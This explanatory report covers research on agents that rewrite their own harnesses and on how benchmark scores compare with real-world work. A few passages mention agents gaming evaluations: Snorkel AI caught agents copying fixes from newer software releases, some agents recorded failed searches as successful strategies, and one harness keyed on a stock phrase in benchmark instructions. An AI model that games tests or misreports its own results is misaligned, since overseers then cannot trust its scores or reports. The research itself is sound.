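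On four websites in the WebArena benchmark, agents that retried failed tasks after learning from them succeeded on between 3.5% and 15.4% of them. But performance on unseen tasks rarely improved for long, and often fell. With one method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on unseen shopping tasks fell from 31.1 to 23.8. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with another method. Extending the agents' experience to 800 household tasks did not change the general pattern.

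Many of the lessons were wrong. In one household task, an agent had to find a statue and look at it under a lamp. It spent 20 steps searching drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Zhao and colleagues reviewed updates from two models by hand and found that 25% to 53% misidentified the cause of failure, depending on the group. GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer such mistakes than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

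When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified, agents repaired more of their old failures, but in four of five comparisons they still did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. Even correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Learning from successful attempts raised scores on unseen tasks considerably more than telling agents why they had failed or letting them return to a failed task and investigate. A successful attempt shows a whole sequence of actions that works, while a failure may rule out only one such sequence. However, the successful attempts came from tasks the model could reliably solve, so the attempts being compared differed in task difficulty as well as outcome.

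These conditions were harsher than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses benchmark scores to favour better agents in its archive. The study shows that agents may improve little when they rely on their own account of their failures, with no score to correct it.

### Harnesses designed to transfer

One response is to separate general edits from benchmark-specific ones. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agents to write code that both works and resists attack. The agent decides whether to store each edit in a general part of the harness or in a part for the current benchmark, and it can move edits between the two later. On a new benchmark, the agent loads only the general part.

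Researchers used Harmony Harness to evolve a harness on each of two security benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, and tested each harness on the other benchmark. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 42.9% to 57.1% on BaxBench and from 46.7% to 70.0% on SecRepoBench. Harnesses from Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites everything together, scored below the starting point on both, at 39.3% and 36.7%. The tests had only 28 and 30 tasks, so Harmony Harness's gains amount to four and seven tasks. A larger test on CWEval, which has 357 tasks in a different format, is more convincing. The harness evolved on BaxBench gained 14.3 points there and improved in all five programming languages, including two that BaxBench does not use.

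Yu and colleagues credit this transfer to the separation of edits. But their system also differs from Meta-Harness in how it balances function against security, and it has an agent choose which parts of the harness to use for each task. When they added the system's features one at a time, separating edits raised the score on the tasks used for evolution by 3.4 points, and choosing parts for each task raised it by another 10. A similar comparison on the new benchmarks would show which features matter for transfer.

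*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, December 2026) tests transfer to stronger agents. Agents made three attempts at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. When an agent both succeeded and failed at the same task, a model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a rule. Each rule had a trigger, such as passing tests that the agent wrote itself, and guidance, such as checking whether those tests cover every requirement. A program then replayed the rules on records from other tasks and discarded those that fired in almost every attempt, or more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. A further check rejected rules that depended on the solution to the original task.

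A good agent has more to lose from a new rule. If the original harness solves a fraction $p_0$ of tasks, and the new one solves a fraction $r$ of the old failures but fails a fraction $q$ of the old successes, the net gain is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)r - p_0q$$

An agent that solves half its tasks improves if $r$ is larger than $q$, but an agent that solves 90% of them improves only if $r$ is more than nine times $q$.

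Xia and colleagues froze the new harnesses and tested them on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that shares no projects with the tasks used to evolve them, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The best scores came from versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rose from 73.2% to 76.4% on DeepSWE and from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench. The 95% intervals for these gains run from −2.4 to 8.8 points and from −1.1 to 12.4, so either gain could be due to chance. Across three models, two harnesses for each and two benchmarks, all 12 comparisons showed a gain, averaging 3.5 points, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. The comparisons share tasks, so they are not fully independent, but 12 gains out of 12 would be unlikely if the rules had no effect.

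Meta-Harness, which started from the same harness and records as TransHarness, gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for evolution but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, it turned failures into successes in 12.7% of all attempts, close to TransHarness's 13.0%, but it turned successes into failures in 16.8%, compared with 9.7% for TransHarness. Some of these changes would happen in any repeat of the test because agents behave differently from run to run. Still, the difference between the methods suggests that TransHarness does better mainly because it turns fewer successes into failures.

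### What makes a self-edit general

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that changed parts of TransHarness. When Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but replaced the guidance, which told the agent to check the current task, with a fixed correction, the DeepSWE score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the original harness's 73.2%. Keeping the guidance but giving it at the first opportunity, instead of waiting for the trigger, reduced the score to 72.6%. An early version of one rule told the agent to run a project's tests and fix any failures. A reviewer changed it to fix only failures caused by the agent's own work and report the rest, because in some projects tests fail for unrelated reasons.

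An edit is therefore more likely to transfer if it helps the agent find out what the current task requires than if it supplies an answer from earlier tasks. The warning that a file has not changed is useful in any programming project, while the rule that picks a particular option in LiveMath works only as long as the question writers keep making that option correct.

TransHarness also scored higher on DeepSWE when its rules were drawn from more tasks. It scored 69.9% with 25 tasks and 70.8% with 50, both below the original score, then 74.3% with 75 and 76.4% with 100. Each score comes from a single harness and the differences between neighbouring scores are small, but the trend fits Liu and colleagues' argument that comparing several attempts helps to distinguish a real weakness from a chance failure.

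Even a well-designed edit to the harness helps only if the harness is holding the agent back. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an editing tool that could only replace whole files, and fixing this obvious fault helped on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' agents already had what they needed for most of Terminal-Bench. TransHarness did improve harnesses that were already good on that benchmark, but the changes raised scores by only a few points.

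All the successful transfers between benchmarks were from one kind of computer work to another. Terminal-Bench was the furthest from the tasks used for evolution, since it includes data processing and scientific computing as well as programming. None of these experiments evolved a harness on software tasks and then tested it on contracts or medical records.

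## Whether gains build on one another when benchmarks come in succession

An agent that has improved its harness on one benchmark can keep rewriting it on the next. The transfer experiments described so far froze the harness before changing the benchmark, so they could show whether old edits still helped, but not whether the agent had become better at finding new ones.

### The cost test

Suppose that an agent with a fixed model climbs five benchmarks in turn, each to the same level, and that the first climb costs 100 units of computing. If every climb costs the same, the total is 500. If each costs 20% less than the one before, the total is

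$$100 + 80 + 64 + 51.2 + 41.0 \approx 336$$

The agent has become better at improving only in the second case. The final scores are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from a list of rising scores. The gap between the two totals widens with every further benchmark. If each benchmark continued to take 20% less than the one before, an endless series would take 500 units in total, the same as the first five benchmarks without compounding.

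The computing needed for each gain can fall for reasons other than compounding. The fifth benchmark may be easier than the first, or the agent's old edits may give it a head start. Researchers can check for both with a cold start, in which a copy of the agent with the original harness gets the same budget on the fifth benchmark alone. If the agent starts with a higher score than the copy, that suggests transfer, and if it gains more per unit of computing, that suggests compounding. The second comparison is imperfect because the last few points on a benchmark are usually the hardest to gain, which puts an agent that starts higher at a disadvantage.

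The measure of compute also has to include failed attempts. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) proposes counting every model call that an agent uses to practise or to revise its tools and notes, including revisions that the system rejects. Researchers have mostly fixed the compute budget and compared the resulting scores, rather than fixing a score and comparing the compute needed to reach it.

### Optimising the same agent twice

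In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimised an agent running GPT-5.5 in two rounds. The first round used 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then tested the agent on those tasks and ten new ones, and in the second round optimised it on all 22. They compared three methods, each limited to 200 trial runs per round. GEPA edited only the agent's prompt, and Meta-Harness edited only its code. RELAI-VCL could edit both, and it rejected any change that made the agent fail tasks it had previously solved.

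| Success rate | Baseline (never optimised) | GEPA | Meta-Harness | RELAI-VCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, after round one | 62.5% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% |
| 22 tasks, before round two | 56.8% | 54.5% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| 22 tasks, after round two | 56.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Lifetime average (mean of the three) | 58.7% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 76.4% |

All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, the company that makes RELAI-VCL. They conclude that gains compounded only with their method, and they attribute this to its rule against breaking earlier successes.

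These results come from a very small sample. The agent attempted each task twice, so every score on the 22 tasks comes from 44 attempts. In the second round, RELAI-VCL rose from 32 successes to 34, and GEPA fell below the baseline by one success. The lifetime average mostly reflects the first round. If RELAI-VCL had stopped after that round, its average would have been 74.9%.

Wang and colleagues' summary table lists positive transfer only for RELAI-VCL, but Meta-Harness showed it too. On the ten new tasks alone, the baseline succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and RELAI-VCL in 13. The published totals imply 14 for Meta-Harness and 7 for GEPA. GEPA's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks, so overfitting probably explains its poor result.

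A rule against breaking old successes is a sensible safeguard. Meta-Harness lost four successes in its second round that it would have preserved by keeping the old harness. But RELAI-VCL also had more kinds of edit available, and Wang and colleagues did not test it without the rule. Their result suggests that a second round need not undo the first. They ran no cold start, in which an unoptimised agent would have received the second budget on all 22 tasks, so the result does not show that the first round reduced the budget needed for the second.

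### How a new benchmark can undo the last

Without such a safeguard, the losses can be severe. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) evolved a harness on one type of programming task and then on another, keeping the same DeepSeek model. Meta-Harness raised the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 82% to 94%. After five further rounds on FeatureBench, where the agent adds new features to software, the SWE-bench score fell to 32%. After five rounds on SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests for bugs instead of fixing them, it was close to zero.

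Scores fell mostly because of checks that suited only the new benchmark. On SWT-Bench, the harness had learned to reject any submission that changed files other than tests, which makes fixing a bug impossible. When Zhao and colleagues added this rule to a harness that scored 96% on SWE-bench, the score fell to 0%. Adding instructions learned on FeatureBench lowered the score from 96% to 66%, partly because the harness then blocked commands that download software.

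In one version of the experiment, Meta-Harness avoided the conflict by requiring submissions for test-writing tasks to contain only tests, but it identified those tasks by a stock phrase in SWT-Bench's instructions. After the researchers reworded the instructions, the harness no longer developed a separate rule for each type of task.

The study used only 30 to 50 tasks per benchmark, and nothing in the second stage rewarded the agent for preserving its old skills. The damage is also easier to repair than forgetting in a model's weights, since a programmer can read and delete the rule that caused it. A developer could instead keep a separate harness for each type of task. That would preserve every gain, but the gains would not build on one another, because the agent would start each new type of task with nothing from the others.

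### Five benchmarks together, then a new one

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, mixed benchmarks from the start, so that every edit had to work across several kinds of task. Each of four models began with a 49-line harness that did little more than call the model and run its commands. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, which included command-line work, software repair and customer service for a bank. The same model then used the harness to read the records and edit the harness itself, so a better harness could also help with the next edit. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks.

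| Model | Original harness | After five rounds | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The gains of about 5 points put the two stronger models level with Claude Code and Codex, which are hand-built harnesses. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other.

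GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own harness by misreading the evidence. It wrote code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long, which also removed information it needed. The model then spent longer on tasks, mistook this for useless repetition and deleted even more. Over three rounds, it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000, and the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. The decline went unchecked because Xu's system accepted any edit that ran without crashing, whether or not the score had gone up.

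Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness on five benchmarks that had not been used to evolve it. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but most of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. The original harness had passed every search result to the model in full, and 65 tasks crashed because the results were too long. The evolved harness shortened the results, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Shortening long output is a general improvement, but it helps only on tasks where long output causes problems.

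In a second stage, two of the models worked for two more rounds on Claw-Eval, one of the five benchmarks left out of the first stage. On held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 2.5 points and GLM-5.3-Flash's gained 2.8. The gains were concentrated in tasks with images or video, where the harnesses improved by 10.4 and 17.0 points. The first stage had barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Claw-Eval, which was 68.5 before the five rounds and 68.6 after them. Xu did not run the same two rounds on the original harness, so the experiment can't show whether the first stage increased the gains in the second.

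The second stage also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the first five benchmarks by an average of 2.7 points. On one of them, GAIA2, the score fell from 47% to 38% because a new rule made one category of task impossible. Xu had mixed 20 previously solved tasks into each round to prevent such losses, but this protects only the skills those tasks exercise, and the last sample happened to contain none from that category.

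### Comparing an experienced agent with a cold start

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the cost test in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. They evolved a harness on one benchmark, then evolved it for ten more rounds on another, with five proposed edits per round. They gave the same budget to a harness that had not been evolved on the first benchmark. Some of the inherited harnesses came with a record of earlier edits, which listed the problem each edit addressed, why the edit was made, and its expected and actual results.

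In text classification, the agents moved from three sets of data to eight new ones. Yu and colleagues ran this with two different original harnesses:

| Original harness | What the agent started with | Starting score | After ten rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMemory | Original harness (cold start) | 68.6 | 72.0 | 3.4 |
| NoMemory | Evolved harness and record | 71.4 | 73.6 | 2.2 |
| FewShotAll | Original harness (cold start) | 75.7 | 75.9 | 0.2 |
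| FewShotAll | Evolved harness only | 72.9 | 74.1 | 1.2 |
| FewShotAll | Evolved harness and record | 72.9 | 77.9 | 5.0 |

With NoMemory, the experienced agent finished ahead because it started ahead, but it gained less than the cold start did. This looks like transfer without compounding. With FewShotAll, the inherited harness was a handicap on the new data, and the agent that had only the harness still finished behind the cold start. The agent that also had the record of earlier edits finished two points ahead of the cold start. Some of its 5-point gain probably came from undoing edits that didn't suit the new data, but it finished higher than either alternative, as it would if gains compounded. Each row comes from a single run.

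The coding results give a rough idea of how much computation the record saves. Agents with the record passed the best final score of any other condition by round two when they started from one original harness, and by round five when they started from the other. If the other conditions had needed all ten rounds to reach that score, the saving would be 80% in the first case and 50% in the second, far more than the 20% in the invented example. But they may have reached it before the last round, and each round with the record takes more computation because the model has to read all of it. The score to beat was also only 20.6%, or 34 successes in 165 attempts, so one more success was enough to pass it.

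The benefit of the record is better established than the comparison with a cold start. Yu and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten independently evolved harnesses, which averaged 18.4% at the start of the new benchmark. After ten rounds they averaged 21.7% with the record and 19.3% without it, a difference with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.7 points. The record helped in nine of the ten pairs. None of the pairs included a cold start.

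The advantage of an inherited harness showed no sign of growing over a longer chain. Yu and colleagues passed a harness and its record through four generations of Google's Gemini models, always on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the three generations that inherited a harness, its lead over a freshly evolved one was 3.5 points, then 1.6, then −0.8. If gains compounded, the lead should have grown, although by the last generation both scores were around 95%, which left little room for improvement. Changing the model also mattered far more than changing the harness. With the original harness, the score rose from 17.8% to 70.2% between the first generation and the second.

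*SelfSearch* (2026) tests separately how much a better editor and access to past records contribute. In the full system, each improved agent makes the next edit and can read records of earlier ones. When the original agent made every edit instead, the average score on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 points lower with a GPT model and 2.9 points lower with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records lowered the scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points. These drops would be expected if gains compound, but they are small.

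### Scores and descendants

If agents differ in how well they improve themselves, a system that evolves them should build on the best improvers. The Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar method called SICA favour agents with high benchmark scores, assuming that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. Across the two methods and two benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. Even at the highest correlation, an agent's own score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

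The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its whole family. It estimates the promise of agent $a$ as

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{successes of } a \text{ and all its descendants}}{\text{attempts by } a \text{ and all its descendants}}$$

Suppose that agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its children solve 12 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 18 of 30. A's family succeeds on 45% of tasks and B's on 55%, so the system would tend to build on B, even though A itself solved more tasks. The system adds some randomness to this choice so that families with few attempts also get a chance. In a test that left out the results most directly tied to the answer, a family's success rate correlated with its best descendant's score at 0.51 to 0.87.

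Noise may explain part of the mismatch. Many agents attempt only a few tasks, and ten attempts give a poor estimate of an agent's ability, which would weaken any correlation. A family's record is based on more attempts. But a successful family doesn't prove that its founder was a good improver. Children inherit their parent's code, so a founder may have passed on a useful tool that later agents happened to build on.

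After 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing was clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231, but much of it may come from running edits and tests in parallel, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues also introduced. Even so, the weak correlations mean that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself.

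### Moving the improving procedure to a new domain

Practice at programming may help an agent edit its own code, but writing poetry would not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence on programming. Their system combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure written by people to decide what to change next, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too.

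Zhang and colleagues first evolved the hyperagents on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot to walk. They then moved the hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure the meta agent's skill, they froze it, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds and recorded how much the best one's score rose. A score of 1 would mean agreeing with the human graders every time.

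| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the most direct evidence that something an agent learns about improving can carry over to a different kind of work. The code suggests that it had learned to keep records of its attempts, since the hyperagents had written tools that tracked scores across generations and a memory for conclusions about earlier attempts. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that a recent version accepted 94% of papers and attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit.

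The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The original agent scored 0 at grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that score doesn't measure how well its model could grade. It had failed at predicting paper acceptance for the same reason, so the transferred meta agents had already solved this kind of problem. A fairer starting point would be an agent that already answers in the right format. In one run, Zhang and colleagues started from a strong human-designed grader, and its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

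The advantage also shrank when the meta agent could keep rewriting itself. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with experience from the first two tasks reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced hyperagents improved faster at first, so their experience saved some early rounds. However, rounds are a loose measure of compute, because an evolved agent may call the model more often in each one.

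Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest the fixed set of tasks may be one reason.

### Who chooses the next benchmark

In all of these experiments, people decided what the agent should work on next. Xu looked for benchmarks that were difficult and far from saturated, and Yu and colleagues needed ones on which the inherited harness could still run. Choosing benchmarks requires knowing what the agent can almost do and what would be worth doing, and someone must also write a scoring rule that rewards the right thing. If choosing tasks and deciding how to score them are part of the work of improving, then having people supply the benchmarks makes the agent's contribution look larger than it is.

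The cost test can include the work people do to prepare benchmarks. Suppose each benchmark takes people 100 units of effort to prepare, and the first takes the agent another 100 to climb. If each climb reduces the agent's effort on the next by 20%, the fifth benchmark takes the agent 41 units, a fall of 59%. The total falls by only 30%, from 200 units to 141, and it can never drop below 100 however good the agent becomes. Compounding gains in the agent would then speed up the whole process only until people became the bottleneck.

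Researchers in open-ended search want systems that set their own tasks and keep extending what they can do, without a final goal. This appeals to them because the tasks can become harder as fast as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues propose open-ended search as a way past the plateau in their own experiments. Self-play in Go and chess is a precedent. A program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, and this took programs past human level. But people had supplied the rules of those games, which determine exactly who has won, and most useful work has no such rules.

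An agent that sets its own tasks could choose easy or pointless ones and be misled by its own scores. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an agent can get worse while every accepted edit raises its measured score. For example, an agent might be able to solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit, and so score 0. Each edit speeds up one task and breaks another. After five edits the agent scores 5 out of 10, but it can solve only five tasks even with unlimited time. Retesting it occasionally with a longer limit would expose the loss. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, describes a practical failure of this kind. Without checks a computer could run, a self-improving system called VERSE ended up selecting the harness it had started with.

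Agents have had some success at a related decision, choosing which version of themselves to build on. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents, which began by choosing at random, rewrite the rule for making this choice. With the rewritten rules, the average score across the first two tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for a rule designed by people, though none of these differences was statistically significant. People still decided what the agents were searching for.

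One reply is that this matters little in practice, because people can keep supplying targets. Developers already buy training environments in large numbers. People also have good reason to keep choosing the tasks, since that is how they tell the system what they want. An agent that needed a new benchmark every month could be extremely useful, and its costs per benchmark could still fall.

This is a good answer for a company that wants better agents, but it attributes the improvement to people and agents together. It is also less convincing where the next target is hard to identify or score, as often happens in research. Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of an agent the same budget, letting one set its own tasks while people set the other's, and comparing them on problems that neither the agents nor those people had chosen.

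## How benchmark scores compare with performance in real work

People who use an AI system's work may judge it by standards that differ from a benchmark's. Researchers have asked users to judge AI systems' work, timed workers with and without AI, and given AI systems jobs that clients once paid professionals to do. In most of these studies, benchmark scores overstated how often the work was good enough to use.

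### Whether maintainers would accept the code

SWE-bench grades a fix by running tests. In a real project, the programmers who maintain the code decide whether to merge a fix into the official version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these two standards in March 2026. It had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 fixes by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

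Maintainers can also reject good code, so METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted the models' results accordingly:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with a fix the maintainers would merge}}{0.68}$$

A model therefore scores 50% if the maintainers would merge its fixes for 34% of tasks. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests fell short of the maintainers' standard. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

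METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more faulty tests, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that a model often failed. If tests often reject valid fixes, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected fix. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. It is unclear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

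### FrontierCode and unstated requirements

*Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, that grades code by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their grading criteria cover the quality of the code and its tests as well as whether the code works. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores 0, and the rest receive a weighted score. A model that fails a blocking criterion on half the tasks and earns 90% on the others would score 45%, so the score is not the percentage of solutions a maintainer would merge.

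Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks and more requirements that the agent has to work out. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, which a thorough programmer would also fix. Most coding benchmarks instead state their requirements explicitly. The instructions for one Terminal-Bench task list the features the agent can leave out and specify how many times faster the new code must run.

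| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on version 2.0, at 49.1%.

Overfitting to the old tasks during Cognition's training is unlikely to explain why its own model, SWE-2, fell further behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the new version of the benchmark. SWE-2 was within five points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and by 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit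 of that training carried over in full.

FrontierCode may be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition says its checks often uncovered subtle problems in the merged code. Some accepted human work would therefore probably lose marks too, so a score below 50% doesn't show how far a model is behind a typical human contributor. Scores are also low on Senior SWE-bench, a similar test. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists a best "tasteful solve rate" of 39.3%. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the score after it caught agents cheating, for instance by copying fixes from newer releases of the software.

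### Timing developers with and without AI

A developer can still benefit from code that needs repairs if repairing it takes less time than writing it from scratch. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 experienced developers, who worked on real problems in open-source projects they knew well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

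The leading models at the time solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. METR's later finding about merging offers a partial explanation, because developers who have to review and repair half of the code that passes its tests may lose the time they saved by not writing it.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested early-2025 tools, which were far less capable than today's agents, on people who had little need of help with code they already knew. It is still useful as evidence that workers' own estimates of their speed are a poor substitute for timing them.

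METR had trouble repeating the trial in 2026 because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study or held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. The reluctance to work without AI suggests that developers value the tools, but given the first trial's results, it shouldn't be treated as proof of a speed-up.

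### GDPval and its held-out version

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers a much wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The model receives instructions and reference files and must produce a finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet. Experts in the occupation then compare its work with a human professional's. In the first results, they judged the best model's work as good or better in just under half of the comparisons.

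The latest scores are not directly comparable, because many come from AI judges. OpenAI found that its own automated grader agreed with experts about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a version with 213 of the 220 public tasks, graded by Gemini 3 Flash. Mercor sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, and it has also extended GDPval with held-out tasks. The scores that Mercor gives for the two versions differ considerably:

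| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Harder tasks or stricter marking could have lowered every score, but they less readily explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. The other models may have gained more from practice on tasks like the public ones, or the AI judge may favour their style on those tasks. There is also reason for some caution about the public scores, because Mercor's *GDPval* page lists the highest as 79.9%, which is lower than four of the five in the table. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer useful.

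### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of these projects for clients. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version.

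The selection covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out some software work because their graders could not easily examine it in a web browser.

Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it fulfils the brief as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass both tests. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still looked unprofessional.

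Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost every project failed. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time:

$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951$$

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The margin of error for Fable 5 is roughly plus or minus 5 points, so chance cannot explain the increase from 2.5%.

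Some of the increase may come from a better harness. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The later ones had $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. Separating the contributions of model and harness would require running an older model under the new conditions.

The automation rate also counts a nearly finished project as a failure, even if a freelancer could complete the agent's draft in an hour and might save a day's work. A rate of 15.8% therefore means agents can take over few of these projects completely, but it doesn't measure how much they could help the people doing them.

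### Which occupations have benchmarks

In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 individual tasks, or about 5%.

| Group of occupations | Occupations covered |
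|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor would profit from demand for more tests. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the post that announced the company's $750 million fundraising in November, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that every job in the economy would need its own agents. The map counts only public benchmarks for agents that are not yet saturated. An occupation therefore looks uncovered if companies test for it privately or models have already mastered its benchmarks.

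Even so, the uneven coverage matters because progress in computing is easy to see from its many tests, while progress in teaching or nursing could be fast or slow without showing up in the usual charts. Five questions on one task are also weak evidence about the rest of an occupation.

### Why good scores may not carry over

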